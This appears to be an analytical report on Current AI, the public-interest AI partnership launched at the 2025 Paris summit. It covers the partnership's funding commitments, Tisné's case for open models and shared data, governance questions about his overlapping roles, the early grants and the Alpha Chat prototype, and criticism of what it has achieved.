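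It is less clear how many of the nine promised money. Current AI attributed part of the $400 million to "other leading governments" without naming them. It reported that the eight had committed to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest, which is a political promise. France was the only government among the core partners. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts its contribution at €100 million, which was about a quarter of the total at the February 2025 exchange rate. No breakdown of the rest has come to light, so the shares of Google and of Tisné's own organisation are unknown.

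Kahn called the $400 million an endowment, which normally means money that a foundation already holds and invests. Later reports use the word "commitments", which is safer because it doesn't imply that the money is already in hand.

### The summit declaration

The summit's closing declaration does not name Current AI. According to the English text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, founding members "have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support existing public and private initiatives, make them less fragmented, and reduce digital divides. The declaration gives no budget and does not identify the founding members, but the description and timing leave little doubt that it refers to Tisné's project. The platform is the first of the declaration's three actions, ahead of work on AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

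The signatories were 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. They included China, India and all nine of Current AI's country partners. The other 49 countries therefore endorsed a platform they had not joined.

The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Computer Weekly reported strong criticism of both. The refusals probably made little difference to Current AI, because signing did not oblige anyone to fund it. American money was central to the project anyway. Every core partner except the French government was an American company or foundation or, like the AI Collaborative, part of an American philanthropy.

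### Tisné's case for the project

Just before the launch, Tisné told Kahn that he saw data as the bottleneck because the data that could help cure cancer, or help people analyse government policies, is often not on the internet. Governments hold much of it, but the public cannot easily access it. Governments could also create valuable datasets that companies cannot, and Tisné wanted them to do this securely and without exposing private information.

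In the launch release, Macron said that Current AI would give many partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power". Tisné described the project differently, and his description fitted the budget better.

Tisné also wanted to fund smaller models for specific uses. A model that only has to find tumours on scans can be quite small, and its developers can check fairly thoroughly whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. It also takes less energy to train and run. The largest models, however, have the advantage in work that needs broad knowledge or long chains of reasoning.

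Finally, he told Kahn that countries other than the United States and China were "more in the same boat" than they thought. He thought the market could still move towards either a few firms with proprietary models or open models that anyone could use.

A year later, he turned this remark into a programme in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay he wrote for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques ahead of the next summit in the series, held in Delhi in February 2026. The title refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of countries that tried to stay neutral in the Cold War. Tisné pointed out that it does not refer to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

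He started from the "stack", the layers of technology behind an AI product. He counted four:

- infrastructure, meaning chips and the cloud services that run on them
- models
- data
- applications, where people meet the technology

He argued that only the United States and China can hope to control all four, and that other countries should stop trying. Each should decide which parts it must own, which it can safely buy from abroad for now, and which it should develop openly with others. Tisné used "sovereignty" to mean resilience, or not depending on the choices of a few suppliers, whereas most governments take it to mean ownership. A health ministry that rents a proprietary model has a problem if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the product. With an open model, it can keep its copy and hire someone else to maintain it.

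The essay also gives a fuller version of his argument about data. The computing performance that a given sum buys had doubled roughly every two years for a decade, or about 32-fold in total, while methods of sharing data had "largely plateaued". In his example, researchers looking for a cure for breast cancer would need records of how patients responded to treatment, and probably genetic data too. Patients will hesitate to provide these if an insurer, a mortgage lender or an employer might use them. He therefore wanted money for technical methods that separate data from models and for forms of governance that patients would trust. He admitted that few such schemes had reached a useful scale.

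Critics say sovereignty hinders innovation, but Tisné argued that being locked into one vendor's products does. His answer on computing power is less complete. He called data centres necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that models of similar capability were becoming commodities, though he acknowledged important differences among the most advanced ones. Openness reduces dependence on model developers much more than on infrastructure suppliers, because a country can run an open model without its developer's permission but still needs chips, and few companies make the best ones.

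Current AI does not fit the idea of non-alignment perfectly, because many of its funders are American. Tisné might reply that this is no contradiction, since he wrote that the aim was to create choice and many partnerships and did not ask countries to avoid American companies. Of the five countries he named as having much in common (France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco), all but India were already country partners.

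### Envoy, funder and chair

At the launch, Tisné was the summit's envoy, the head of a core partner and the founder of Current AI. He later became chair of Current AI's board, according to his biography on the website of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. It was public from the start that his roles overlapped, since Kahn identified him as both envoy and chief executive in the same sentence, but the launch release describes him only as the founder of Current AI.

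There are ordinary reasons for such an arrangement. An organiser who already brings one donor can more easily attract others to a new fund, and large funders often sit on the boards of the bodies they pay for. But the arrangement could also put Tisné on both sides of a decision. He was one of France's summit envoys, and France promised €100 million to an organisation he had founded. It is not public who in the government approved the sum, or whether Tisné advised on it.

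The question could come up again if, for example, ROOST, the online-safety non-profit that the AI Collaborative helped to found, applied to Current AI for money. Tisné would then be chairing Current AI's board while running the AI Collaborative. Many foundations have recusal rules that require a board member with an interest in an application to leave the room and not vote.

No recusal rule or declaration of interests for Current AI appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none exists, because non-profits often keep these documents internal. There also seems to be no published criticism of Tisné's overlapping roles, and so no reply from him. Nobody cited here accuses him of acting improperly or gaining personally.

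Current AI shared out responsibility after the launch. It announced an interim committee on 13 May 2025 and advertised for an "initial CEO" on 16 July (Current AI, 2025). By July 2026, the chief executive was Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and had earlier founded an education-hardware company. Her appointment separated the daily running of the organisation from the role of chair, but it does not settle the question about grants, since boards usually approve large ones.

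### Grants and products

Current AI started slowly. In July 2025, five months after the launch, it was looking for a chief executive, and its main announcement that month was a closer partnership with Morocco, at a national AI conference in Rabat. A year later, Stanciuc wrote that it had "just started spending".

The first grants she could have meant came on 19 June 2026, when Current AI announced $3.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of $400 million, for pilot cultural preservation projects in sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab region and the Brazilian Amazon. Current AI will also have spent money on salaries and software development, but no known accounts show its total spending or how much of the promised money the partners have paid in.

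Fundraising also seems to have stalled, at least in public. In July 2026, Stanciuc put total commitments at just over $400 million, nearly the same as at the launch, with $2.5 billion still the target. Some descriptions don't clearly distinguish the commitments from the target. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, wrote in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that Current AI "is mobilizing $2.5 billion", which a reader could easily take to mean money it already has.

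The chatbot in that title is Alpha Chat, Current AI's first product for the general public. It is an experimental prototype and the first milestone of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts. Contributors built the prototype in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, an open language model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The model's developers also released its training data and methods. Current AI chose Apertus after an evaluation compared open models on the origin of their data, openness, governance and command of languages.

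Alpha Chat differs from a typical commercial chatbot in several ways. It does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting. Users can see how much time and energy they have spent and which tools the system uses during a conversation, and they can delete all their data with one click. The energy display is a small step towards measuring AI's environmental impact, one of the aims in the launch release.

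The seven weeks are good evidence for Tisné's claim that a public body can take an existing model and concentrate on the product. But they don't include the work that went into Apertus, which needed a national supercomputing centre. The research programme behind it, the Swiss AI Initiative, allocated 8.5 million hours of processor time in a single round of project funding, equivalent to about 970 advanced chips running for a year. Current AI could treat computing power as a secondary problem partly because Switzerland had already paid for it. A country that wants its own model would have to pay for the computing power itself.

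No user figures for Alpha Chat or tests against commercial chatbots have come to light, so it is too early to call it an alternative to them. The project has continued, introducing a second version, Alpha v0.2, in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules."

Current AI also released a catalogue of open-source AI at the start of July 2026. The first version covers 421 products in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). About 24,400 other items had not yet been researched or scored. Willison, a software developer, found the data more exciting than the map because Current AI had published it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. A funder could use such a catalogue to see where open tools are missing before deciding what to fund, so this one would have been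 even more useful before the first grants.

None of these products is a shared health dataset of the kind Tisné emphasised in 2025 and 2026. Such datasets take years to negotiate with hospitals and regulators, so their absence after 17 months is not surprising. But he had called data the bottleneck, and the best-documented results so far are a chatbot and a software catalogue.

### Criticism of the results

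Current AI's budget was tiny beside the private investment that France announced at the same summit. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, put that investment at €109 billion, much of it for data centres. This was about 280 times Current AI's $400 million and some 45 times the $2.5 billion that the partnership hoped to raise. Macron's figure also consisted of promises spread over several years, made by companies that expected to profit. The comparison is little help in judging whether $400 million is enough for datasets and open tools, but it shows that public-interest AI was a small part of what came out of the summit.

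Mike Bracken of Public Digital defended Current AI, telling Computer Weekly that it had a mandate and funding. He said the world had plenty of ethics committees and think tanks but no global public institution that created AI assets. Bracken belonged to the Global Tech Thinkers group that Tisné co-chaired, so he was not a neutral observer. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the launch an important contribution to building AI capacity around the world.

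Google's and Salesforce's money raises a different concern, because both companies sell AI products of the kind Current AI means to offer an alternative to. Bdeir, quoted by Stanciuc, answered that the backers are "not investors, they're funders" and expect no financial return. But a company can benefit in other ways. Birhane, who spoke on the track's panel at the summit, warned that good, representative health data could bring large technology companies huge benefits and the public none. She did not mention Current AI, but its plan to open up health data carries this risk. Controlled access would help if the terms limited commercial use or required something in return. Current AI does not seem to have published such terms.

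Birhane complained more broadly that public-interest AI usually amounts to more AI. She described three common versions: giving public institutions the means to build their own systems, applying AI to social problems, and improving existing systems with better data. Current AI has elements of all three. She argued that none does much about the power of the largest companies. She preferred independent audits, public records of government AI contracts, support for unions and legal action, and tools that let people refuse AI altogether.

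The declaration gives her some support. Its signatories listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities, but none of the three actions that followed limited large companies. Tisné shared her worry about monopolies and wanted to weaken them by funding alternatives. Macron likewise said that Current AI would help diversify the market. This approach can work only if people switch, so a free chatbot has to be good enough to compete with far better-funded products. The governments that signed would have to impose any limits on the companies.

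The two were closer on auditing. Birhane wanted independent audits whose results reach people who can act on them, and Current AI had promised to fund auditing and transparency as part of its work on accountability. By late 2026, Current AI's announced grants and products included no major auditing project.
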